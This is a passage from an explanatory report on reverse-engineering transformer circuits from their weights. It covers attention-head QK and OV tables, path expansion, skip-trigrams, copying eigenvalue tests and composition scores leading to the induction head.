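# Reverse-engineering circuits from transformer weights: the induction head and the work that followed

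## What a transformer computes and what its weights can tell us

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes, in enough detail that a person could follow it. A network's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. A large language model has billions of weights, and training doesn't label any of them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compare the work to turning a compiled program back into source code that a human can read. They found that they could read much of the computation in very small language models by multiplying the right weight matrices together.

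The approach began with image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how the classifier InceptionV1 builds curve detectors from simpler line and curve detectors, and worked out the algorithm from the connecting weights. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then rebuilt that algorithm as an artificial network in *Curve Circuits*. In this literature, a circuit is a set of model parts and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation.

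### From token to prediction

The language models in this report are decoder-only transformers, the design of GPT-3 and most large language models today. Given some text, such a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of entries long. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. Each vocabulary entry has a column in the embedding matrix, $W_E$, which is a vector of $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers. The computation at each position in the text starts from the column for the token at that position.

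The vector is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. The model is a stack of layers, each made of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Both compute something from the stream and add the result back in. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, lightly adapted:

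$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^{l}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $a_i^{l}$ and $m_i^{l}$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the sum of the embedding and all outputs up to that point. A layer can cancel an earlier output only by adding its negative.

Only the attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each copying information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. There are usually four times as many neurons as stream dimensions, and the MLP layers hold about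 two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the stream vector into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, giving positive probabilities that add up to one. Raising one token's logit by 1 therefore multiplies the ratio of its probability to any other token's by about 2.7.

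### One attention head, written two ways

A head has four matrices. The query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each map a stream vector of $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers to a smaller vector of $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers, often 64 or 128. The output matrix $W_O$ maps a vector of $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers back to $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers. A head usually processes position $i$ as follows.

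1. Compute a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ for the current position, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$.
2. Score each $j$ by the dot product $q_i^\top k_j$, divided by the constant $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, and apply softmax over all $j$. The results $A_{ij}$ are the attention weights. A head "attends to" position $j$ when $A_{ij}$ is large.
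3. Average the values with those weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
4. Add $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

Queries, keys and values suit efficient code. They are a poor place to look for meaning, and they drop out if one substitutes the definitions. The score becomes

$$q_i^\top k_j = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, x_j$$

and the output becomes

$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j = \sum_j A_{ij} \, W_O W_V \, x_j$$

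The four matrices enter the computation only as two products, which Elhage and colleagues call $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes once it attends. Both products are large square matrices, so running a model in this form would be very slow, but that hardly matters for analysis.

$W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ can be studied separately because they do separate jobs. $W_{OV}$ does not appear in the formula for the head's own attention weights, and $W_{QK}$ affects the output only through those weights. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which we run the model once, record every attention weight, and then run it again with the weights frozen at the recorded values. In a model without MLP layers, and leaving normalisation aside, the logits in the second run are a linear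 function of the input tokens, because the only nonlinearity was in computing the attention weights.

Both products also have low rank. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it can produce as output, and the rank of a product cannot exceed the smallest dimension of any of its factors. In most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues trained, the stream had 768 dimensions and each head had 64. $W_{OV}$ is therefore a 768 by 768 matrix with almost 590,000 entries, but everything it transmits passes through 64 numbers. The head reads content from a subspace of at most 64 dimensions and writes to a subspace of at most 64, so different heads can use the same stream without much interaction.

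A second reason to prefer the products is that the separate matrices are partly arbitrary. For any invertible $d_{\text{head}}$ by $d_{\text{head}}$ matrix $S$, replacing $W_V$ by $S W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O S^{-1}$ leaves their product, and therefore the head's behavior, unchanged. For this reason, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) treats the two products as the canonical description of a head. However, many newer models use rotary position encoding, which inserts a rotation between $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so a head has one QK matrix per distance.

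### Why a single weight has no meaning

Take one entry of $W_V$, say the number in row 5 and column 200. It sets how strongly coordinate 200 of the stream affects coordinate 5 of the value vector. But coordinate 200 stands for nothing in particular. Choose any rotation matrix $R$, so that $R^\top R$ is the identity. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$ on the left, and every matrix $W$ that reads from it by $R^\top$ on the right. The stream vector is now $Rx$ wherever it used to be $x$, and each reading matrix receives

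$$(W R^\top)(R x) = W x$$

Every query, key, value, neuron and logit comes out the same, although nearly every weight is different.

Real transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, which could in principle invalidate the argument. The simpler method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) showed how to fold the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices, which leaves an equivalent RMSNorm model, and proved that such a model computes the same function after any rotation. The paper applied this result to models of up to 70 billion parameters, rotating them so that the least important directions lined up with coordinates and then deleting those coordinates.

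Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried random rotations on a model with 200 million parameters. The average prediction error barely changed from its baseline of about 3.02 nats, and retraining from a different random seed makes a much larger difference. However, they also found that training does not treat all coordinates alike. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values that a random choice of axes would almost never produce. The likely cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. Models trained with scrambled coordinates performed just as well, so the favoured axes seem to be a by-product of training that the model does not need.

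Theus and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent difference between two models is only a difference of coordinates. They took GPT-2 models trained independently from different starting points, rotated the residual stream of one to fit the other, and matched up their heads and neurons. They could then blend the two models' weights in any proportion with little or no loss of accuracy.

Rotating the residual stream changes individual weights, but it doesn't change a product of weights whose input and output both lie outside the stream. Tokens have fixed coordinates because each coordinate is a particular vocabulary entry. MLP neurons do too, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the embedding of "Barack" is $(1, 0)$, and the unembedding row for "Obama" is $(3, 0)$. Their dot product is 3, so "Barack" adds 3 to the logit of "Obama".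 If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, the vectors become roughly $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(2.12, 2.12)$, but their dot product is still 3.

The matrix $W_U W_E$ holds this number for every pair of tokens. A head adds two more such tables. $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ contains the attention score for each pair of tokens, and $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ contains the effect of each attended token on each logit. The names QK circuit and OV circuit often refer to these longer products too. Path expansion uses these tables to rewrite a model as a sum of separate routes from input token to output logit. Rotating the stream leaves the tables unchanged, but it changes the entries of the short products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$. Only the overall properties of the short products, such as rank and eigenvalues, stay the same.

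The same multiplication works between two parts in the middle of a model. If an early layer writes with the matrix $W_O^1$ and a later layer reads with $W_I^2$, then $W_I^2 W_O^1$ connects them directly, however many layers lie between. The entries of this product, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, measure how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. They don't include indirect routes, where a third part reads the earlier layer's output and passes on something new, or account for layers in between that erase the information. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads erase information by reading a direction and writing back its negative.

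Multiplying weights together across a nonlinearity also gives misleading results. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from InceptionV1, where some neurons detect object boundaries by responding to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. Multiplying the weights through two layers cancels the two cases, so fine texture appears to have no effect on these neurons, even though it excites them in one context and inhibits them in the other.

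A further obstacle is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal vectors that stands for one recognisable property of the input. In superposition, these directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap. Olah and colleagues proposed superposition to explain why one InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The pressure towards superposition is particularly strong in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, there are 100 times as many neurons below as the stream has dimensions, and the stream must connect them to just as many above. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads can be just as mixed as neurons. The overlap makes weights harder to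 interpret because some virtual weights are only interference weights, connections that exist because two features happen to share dimensions.

### Reading, watching and intervening

Evidence for a claim about a mechanism can come from the weights, from the activations (the internal values the model computes when it runs on a text), or from what happens when a researcher changes the activations.

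The advantage of analyzing weights is that it requires no choice of example text. An entry in a head's token table holds for every input on which that head attends to that token. The weights don't show how often this happens, or whether it matters when it does. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) computes, for each head in four models with rotary encoding, how much its QK matrix changes with the distance between tokens, relative to its size at distance zero. Heads with a low value were more likely to be induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. The rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74 in models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The weights alone therefore help predict which heads are induction heads, but only loosely, since the ten strongest induction heads in the largest model were spread over the bottom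 30% of the ranking. Bento also had to run the models to find out which heads were induction heads, and states that the value measures what a head can do, not what it does on a given input.

Watching activations fills part of that gap. One can plot a head's attention weights on a paragraph, or apply the "logit lens", which multiplies the stream at an intermediate layer by $W_U$ to show which next tokens lead at that depth. Both give direct evidence of what happens on that text, but they do not establish that later layers use what the researcher sees. Attention plots can also mislead, because many heads attend to a default token when they find no match. The value vector there is small, so a bright spot in the plot may mean the head moved almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector.

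Researchers have to interfere with a part of a model to learn what it causes. In ablation, they remove the part, or replace its output with zero or with its average over many texts, and see what changes. In patching, they replace an internal value with the value from a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers save the output of one MLP layer from a run on the Louvre prompt, insert it at the same place in a run on the Colosseum prompt, and compare the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". They repeat this for every layer. Because the prompts share their grammar and differ in the landmark, a shift toward "Paris" points to the layers that handle the landmark. Zeroing a layer instead would also disturb everything else it does.

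The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Putting values from a corrupted prompt into a normal run tests whether a part is necessary for the behaviour, and putting normal values into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If an answer requires both part A and part B, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either part is enough on its own, corrupting one leaves the answer intact, and restoring one repairs it. Trained models contain this second kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that are idle until a researcher ablates the head that normally does the job, and cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. An ablation can therefore make an important head look minor. Patching and ablation results also hold only for the kind of prompt that the researcher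 tried.

A deeper worry is that the altered model may no longer be the model one wanted to understand. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the model's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$, and two of them, measured from the centre, are $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Patching the first coordinate of the first state into the second gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc, so the model never reaches it by itself. They measured shifts of this general kind for three common intervention methods in real networks. Often the shift is harmless because later layers ignore its direction. But in small networks built for the purpose, they showed that it can activate a dormant pathway, which gives the expected answer through a mechanism the model never normally uses. It is unclear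 how often that happens in trained language models because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows beforehand which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model performs. An explanation can predict every output correctly and still be unfaithful if the model computes those outputs in some other way. Researchers usually estimate faithfulness by ablating or corrupting everything outside a proposed circuit and checking how much of the behaviour remains. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which reviews criticism of these methods, notes that the score is informative but depends heavily on how researchers corrupt the input and which metric they choose. A mechanism first derived from the weights can be tested more stringently, because researchers can use the derivation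 to predict which patches should work and which should fail before running them.

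## One attention layer: turning weights into tables of tokens

Elhage and colleagues worked up to the induction head through a series of small models, and the smallest has no layers at all. It looks up the embedding of the current token and multiplies it straight away by the unembedding matrix, so its logits at position $i$ are

$$W_U W_E \, t_i$$

Here $t_i$ is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the entry for the token at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector picks out one column of the matrix. The whole model is therefore a table with a column for every current token and a row for every possible next token.

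A model that predicts the next token from the current one alone can do no better than bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token directly follows another. Training pushes each column towards the logarithms of those frequencies. If "Obama" follows "Barack" forty times as often as some other word does, the two logits in the "Barack" column should differ by $\ln 40$, or about 3.7. The fit is only approximate because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and a model with a 768-dimensional stream has about 77 million weights to represent them.

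### Path expansion

An attention layer gives the model access to earlier tokens. The stream at position $i$ starts as $W_E t_i$, and each head $h$ adds $\sum_j A^h_{ij} W^h_{OV} W_E \, t_j$ to it. Multiplying the total by $W_U$ gives the logits of a one-layer attention-only model:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E \, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij} \; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E \, t_j$$

Multiplying out the brackets turns a product of layers into a sum of paths. This is the simplest form of path expansion. With 12 heads, as in most of Elhage and colleagues' models, the sum has 13 terms. One is the direct path, which bypasses the attention layer and is the same expression as the zero-layer model. The other 12 each go through one head.

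Each head's term contains $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$, the longer OV product from the previous section, or OV table for short. It has a column for each attended token and a row for each token whose logit changes. The attention weights depend on the matching QK table:

$$A^h_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j \left( \frac{t_i^\top \; W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E \; t_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \right)$$

The entry in row $B$ and column $A$ of this QK table is the attention score, before scaling and softmax, from a current token $B$ to an earlier token $A$.

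These equations leave out two details of the real models, position and normalisation. Elhage and colleagues' models add information about position to the stream just before computing queries and keys, so position affects where a head attends but never enters the OV table. The QK table above omits this effect. One can apply the normalisation before the attention layer to every column of $W_E$ once, in advance. The normalisation before the unembedding multiplies all 13 terms at a given position by a common factor, which changes the size of the contributions but not their proportions.

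In the zero-layer model, the direct path $W_U W_E$ had to predict all the bigram statistics. Here the heads predict some of them, so the direct path only has to supply the rest. Elhage and colleagues found that it often represents pairs that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

There is some theory about how such tables form in training. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, studied attention-only models whose matrices all act directly on the vocabulary, with no smaller embedding in between. They proved that after $s$ small steps of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, starting near zero, the output matrix is close to $s\eta \bar{B}$, where

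$$\bar{B}_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|}$$

$P(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$, $P(j \mid i)$ is how often $j$ follows it, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The matrix holds bigram statistics weighted towards common tokens. The value matrices grow roughly with the square of $s\eta$ and the query-key matrices with its fourth power. Since $s\eta$ is far below 1 in this phase, the model starts to form a bigram table well before it attends to anything selectively. Im and colleagues found that their formulas matched the weights of a model trained on natural text, even after the early phase the theorem covers.

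### Reading the tables

*Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example* shows how the two tables work together in a one-layer, single-head model trained to output the largest integer in a short list of integers between 0 and 63. For the model that reads two-integer lists, the QK table looks like noise when plotted without position. If we add the position vectors for the last and second-to-last places to the embeddings, larger integers get higher scores, whatever the current token is. The OV table has a bright diagonal, meaning that each integer mostly raises its own logit. The head therefore attends to the largest integer and copies it. We can see this for all pairs of integers without running the model.

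A language model has no such tidy pattern, so Elhage and colleagues looked for large entries. They fixed a source token $A$, found the current tokens $B$ with the highest QK scores for $A$, and found the next tokens $C$ that $A$ raises most in the OV table. These three tokens form a skip-trigram, written "$A$ … $B$ $C$". If $A$ occurred anywhere earlier and the current token is $B$, then $C$ becomes more likely. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* explains one of their examples. For the source token "perfect", the tokens that attend to it most strongly include "are", "looks", "is" and "provides". It raises "perfect" itself the most, and "super", "absolute" and "pure" by noticeably less. An earlier "perfect" therefore makes "perfect" more likely to follow "looks".

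Most heads in the one-layer models use a very large share of their capacity for this kind of copying. The OV table makes the attended token and a few similar ones more likely, and the QK table restricts attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. This is a primitive way of learning from context, and it can easily predict the wrong token. In a sentence about a panting dog that ends "it was a hot", such a head makes "dog" more likely. Its effect depends only on whether "dog" occurred earlier and can follow "hot". Detecting whether the text already contained "hot dog" would require information from another head, and therefore a second layer.

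Some other entries make sense only to a reader who knows how the tokenizer splits words. "Ralph", for example, is usually a single token when a space comes before it, but at the start of a paragraph it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Similarly, the skip-trigram "Israel … K nes" makes sense because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing puzzling cases into a search engine and looking at the autocompletions.

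A few heads hardly depend on the tokens. One example in the paper attends to either the current token or the previous one, whatever those tokens are. This preference comes from the position vectors, so the QK table doesn't show it.

### Working with 2.5 billion entries

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. A 12-head model has 24 such tables, which would take up roughly 240 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Nobody needs to store them, though, because the tables have low rank. The OV table is a product of two thin matrices:

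$$W_U W_{OV} W_E = \underbrace{(W_U W_O)}_{50{,}000 \times 64} \; \underbrace{(W_V W_E)}_{64 \times 50{,}000}$$

The two factors together hold 6.4 million numbers, about 400 times fewer than the full table. Each entry is the dot product of a row of the first factor and a column of the second, which takes 64 multiplications. One can therefore compute a column when needed and keep only the largest values. The QK table splits in the same way.

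The largest entries are easier to find than to interpret. Scores in different rows of the QK table are not comparable, because adding a constant to a whole row leaves every attention weight in that row unchanged. Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to normalise them. A small entry can also mislead, since a head may have a weight of zero for a pair of tokens only because another head already handles that pair. Later work applied the same method to features instead of tokens, and *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* points out that the largest entries may not be the most important in that case either. The OV table has nevertheless remained in use, and *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) uses the same token-by-token table for the heads of pretrained language models.

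### Can one read the two tables separately?

Elhage and colleagues use the frozen-attention thought experiment from the previous section to justify reading the tables separately. With the attention weights held fixed, each earlier token adds its column of the OV table, multiplied by its attention weight, to the logits. If two current tokens give the same attention weight to "perfect", "perfect" changes the logits by the same amount in both cases.

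The experiment shows that the two operations are separable, but not that skip-trigrams act independently of one another. In general they don't, because a head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head that attends more to one token attends less to the rest.

No set of independent skip-trigrams can correctly predict the last letter of every string in a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model makes this prediction when the current token is Q. Suppose each earlier letter adds a fixed amount $a$, $b$, $c$ or $d$ to the logit of T minus the logit of F, and Q adds $k$. The two strings ending in T require $a + c + k > 0$ and $b + d + k > 0$, so $a + b + c + d + 2k$ must be positive. The two strings ending in F require $a + d + k < 0$ and $b + c + k < 0$, so the same sum must be negative, which is a contradiction.

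A one-layer model with two heads can do this. The first head attends to B whenever B is present, and writes nothing. If B is absent, it attends to C or D instead, and raises T for C and F for D. The second head attends to A whenever A is present, and writes nothing. If A is absent, it attends to C or D, and raises F for C and T for D. The first head's OV table would show that C raises T and D raises F, which is correct only for the half of the strings without B.

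Trained models use this competition. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a one-layer, two-head model learned to give a particular answer for each unordered pair of signal tokens, numbered 1 to 4. One head attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other head's order was 1, 4, 3, 2. Suppose the input contains 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3, which it does only when 2 is absent, so it raises the answers for every pair containing 3 except (2, 3). The second head attends to 4 and raises the answers for every pair containing 4 except (1, 4). Only the answer for (3, 4) gets a boost from both heads. The gap at (2, 3) in the first head's OV table looks arbitrary without the order of preference in its QK table.

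So the two tables and the position terms are enough to calculate the model's output exactly. A single pair of entries is less reliable, because it gives the effect of a skip-trigram only when the head doesn't attend to other tokens in the text instead.

### An eigenvalue test for copying

Elhage and colleagues also wanted a way to summarise a table without reading through it. They started with copying, which means mapping a token to itself, and tested for it using eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. In an OV table, an eigenvector is a weighted combination of tokens. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. The tokens might be the plural nouns, or all the spellings of one word with and without capitals. Eigenvectors usually have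 both positive and negative entries. The tokens then form two groups, such as singular and plural words, and attending to a token in one group raises that group's logits and lowers the other's.

The OV table is 50,000 by 50,000, which would normally be far too large for computing eigenvalues, but it is the product $AB$ of two thin factors, $A = W_U W_O$ and $B = W_V W_E$. Swapping them gives $BA = W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is only 64 by 64 and has the same nonzero eigenvalues, since $ABv = \lambda v$ implies $BA(Bv) = \lambda (Bv)$. The full table therefore has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and an ordinary computer can find them immediately.

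To turn the eigenvalues into a single score, *Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example* suggests dividing their sum by the sum of their absolute values:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The score is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. A random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, along with many complex ones, so its score should be near zero. Elhage and colleagues found this balanced pattern in the OV tables of a model with randomly initialised weights. In the trained one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had strongly positive eigenvalues, which agreed with what they had seen when reading the tables by hand.

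They regard the test as strong evidence of copying but not as proof. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV table

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so it gets a perfect score. Yet the second token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the first token's logit by 4. This can happen because the eigenvectors are not at right angles to each other. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here $5 - 1 = 4$, and each diagonal entry is a token's effect on its own logit. A positive sum therefore guarantees only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

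Elhage and colleagues considered other measures, such as looking at the diagonal or counting how often a token raises its own probability more than any other token's. These also indicated copying, but none is a definitive test for a copying head. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than individual tokens, helping the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs.

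### The factorisation flaw

The tables also explain a kind of mistake that would be puzzling if we saw only the model's behavior. A head's effect on a skip-trigram is the product of an attention weight, which depends on the source and current tokens, and an OV entry, which depends on the source and next tokens, so neither factor depends on all three.

Suppose a head has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Say that "in" gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.6 and "at" gives it 0.5, and that the OV table has an entry of 5 from "keep" to "mind" and 4 from "keep" to "bay". The head then adds the following amounts to the logits:

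| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |
| keep … at | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 |

The head multiplies the odds of "bay" after "keep … in" by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11, relative to tokens it doesn't affect. After "keep … at", it favours "mind" over "bay". Changing the numbers wouldn't fix both rows, because "mind" and "bay" gain in the same ratio, 5 to 4, in each, and whichever has the larger OV entry will lead in both. Elhage and colleagues call these side effects bugs and often found them in the expanded tables. They thought the head's benefits to the model probably outweighed the bugs, but didn't measure how much harm the bugs do.

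Other parts of the model can compensate. The direct path could subtract 2.4 from "bay" after "in" and 2.5 from "mind" after "at", which would cancel both errors. It would also make these pairs less likely in text without "keep", which matters little if they are rare. The model could also give each phrase its own head. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* mentions this solution for "one … two three" and "one … four five", which would otherwise produce "one … four three".

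With only a dozen heads, separate heads for every phrase soon run out. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) reports on small one-layer models trained on more conflicting skip-trigrams than they had heads. In the example it shows, the model spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads. Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how just two heads can handle a large number of them without error. Applied to the phrases above, the method works like this:

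1. The first head always attends to the current token and predicts as if "keep" had occurred. At "in" it raises "mind", and at "at" it raises "bay".
2. The second head attends to "keep" if it is present, and then writes nothing. If "keep" is absent, it attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the first head added.

The phrase "keep in mind" now works, but neither head's OV table connects "keep" to "mind". A reader would find no large entries in the "keep" column of either table, and would have to compare the two heads to discover that they cancel. The trained models were less tidy, and divided the skip-trigrams between their two heads.

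Another remedy is to change the architecture. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proposes a form of attention with terms for three tokens at a time, so the model would not have to build every phrase from pairs.

### Is a one-layer model fully understood?

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) splits one-layer, one-head attention-only models into the same direct path, QK circuit and OV circuit, and uses the split to prove bounds on how well the models perform. Such a proof shows a stronger understanding than a test on sample inputs, because it also covers inputs that nobody tried.

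A language model's tables are much harder to condense. Elhage and colleagues say that whether they fully understand their one-layer models depends on what "fully understand" means. They compare their situation to looking at the weights of a giant linear regression, or at a large database they know how to query. Every parameter now has a meaning in terms of tokens, and in their view no "algorithmic mystery" is left. But they add that, without a good way to summarise them, the tables contain far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

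## Two attention layers: how the induction head was found

As the "hot dog" example showed, a one-layer model can't take into account which word came before an earlier "dog". A two-layer model can, because its second layer reads a residual stream to which the first layer has already added information from other positions. Elhage and colleagues call it "composition" when one head uses another head's output. Without composition, a second layer would only give the model more skip-trigram heads.

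"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" analyzed one small two-layer attention-only model and found that composition between its attention heads served mainly to build induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "hot dog" has already occurred, the head makes "dog" more likely the next time "hot" comes up, even if the two words rarely go together in the training data.

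### Three kinds of composition

After the first layer, the stream at position $i$ is $x_i = e_i + \sum_g o_i^g$, where $e_i$ is the embedding of the token there and $o_i^g$ is the output of first-layer head $g$. A second-layer head computes its attention scores from two such sums, one for the current position $i$ and one for the attended position $j$. Multiplying out the brackets gives, before scaling,

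$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + \sum_g e_i^\top W_{QK}\, o_j^g + \sum_g (o_i^g)^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + \sum_{g,g'} (o_i^g)^\top W_{QK}\, o_j^{g'}$$

This again applies path expansion, but to attention scores instead of logits. The term with an embedding on each side is the QK table of the one-layer model. All the other terms involve composition. With 12 heads in the first layer, there are 168 of them: 12 with a head's output on the key side only, 12 with one on the query side only, and 144 with one on each side.

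A later head can use an earlier head's output in three ways:

- In K-composition, the earlier head's output at the attended position changes the key there.
- In Q-composition, the earlier head's output at the current position changes the query.
- In V-composition, the earlier head's output at the attended position changes the value, and so changes what the later head moves.

Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, gave a hypothetical example of all three on the podcast AXRP (2023). Suppose a model is completing "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Earlier layers might have marked the last position as one where a city should come next, and "Tower" as a famous landmark that is in Paris. A later head could use Q-composition to read that a city should come next, K-composition to find the landmark, and V-composition to fetch "Paris" instead of "Tower". Nanda expects most real heads to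 use all three to some degree.

V-composition appears as extra paths in the expansion of the logits. A two-layer model has the direct path, one path for each head, and one path for every pair of heads in different layers, whose table is $W_U W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g W_E$. Each pair moves information twice, which amounts to one longer move, so Elhage and colleagues treat the pair as a single "virtual attention head". Q- and K-composition can't be reduced in this way, because they change where the later head attends.

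### Measuring composition from the weights

Expanding everything gives a long list of possible interactions, and most of them could be negligible. To find those worth studying, Elhage and colleagues calculated a composition score for each pair of heads. For K-composition between a first-layer head $g$ and a second-layer head $h$, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^h \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^g \rVert_F}$$

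The Frobenius norm $\lVert M \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. If the keys of head $h$ do not depend on any direction that head $g$ writes to, the product in the numerator is zero. Dividing by the separate norms keeps heads from getting high scores just because their weights are large. Instead of $W_{QK}^h$, the Q-composition score uses its transpose, since queries enter on the other side of the matrix, and the V-composition score uses $W_{OV}^h$.

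Even unrelated heads overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. Wang (2026) later calculated the exact chance level in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. If the two heads' directions are random relative to each other, the squared score averages $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of stream dimensions. With 768 dimensions, that gives a score of about 0.036.

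The top of the scale is less intuitive. Wang shows that the squared score is a weighted average,

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k \, q_l \cos^2 \theta_{kl}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the later head's squared weight on its $k$-th input direction, $q_l$ is the share of the earlier head's squared weight on its $l$-th output direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between the two directions. The score reaches 1 only if each head uses a single direction and the two directions coincide. If two heads share 64 directions and use all of them equally, the match is perfect, but $C^2$ is $64 \times (1/64)^2 = 1/64$ and the score is only 0.125. A score that looks small can therefore indicate a strong connection.

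### From the scores to a hypothesis

When Elhage and colleagues diagrammed the scores for their two-layer model, only K-composition stood out, and only between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. Most heads scored well below the random baseline. The diagram contained an error, described later, but this main connection was real, and it narrowed the question from the whole model to a handful of heads.

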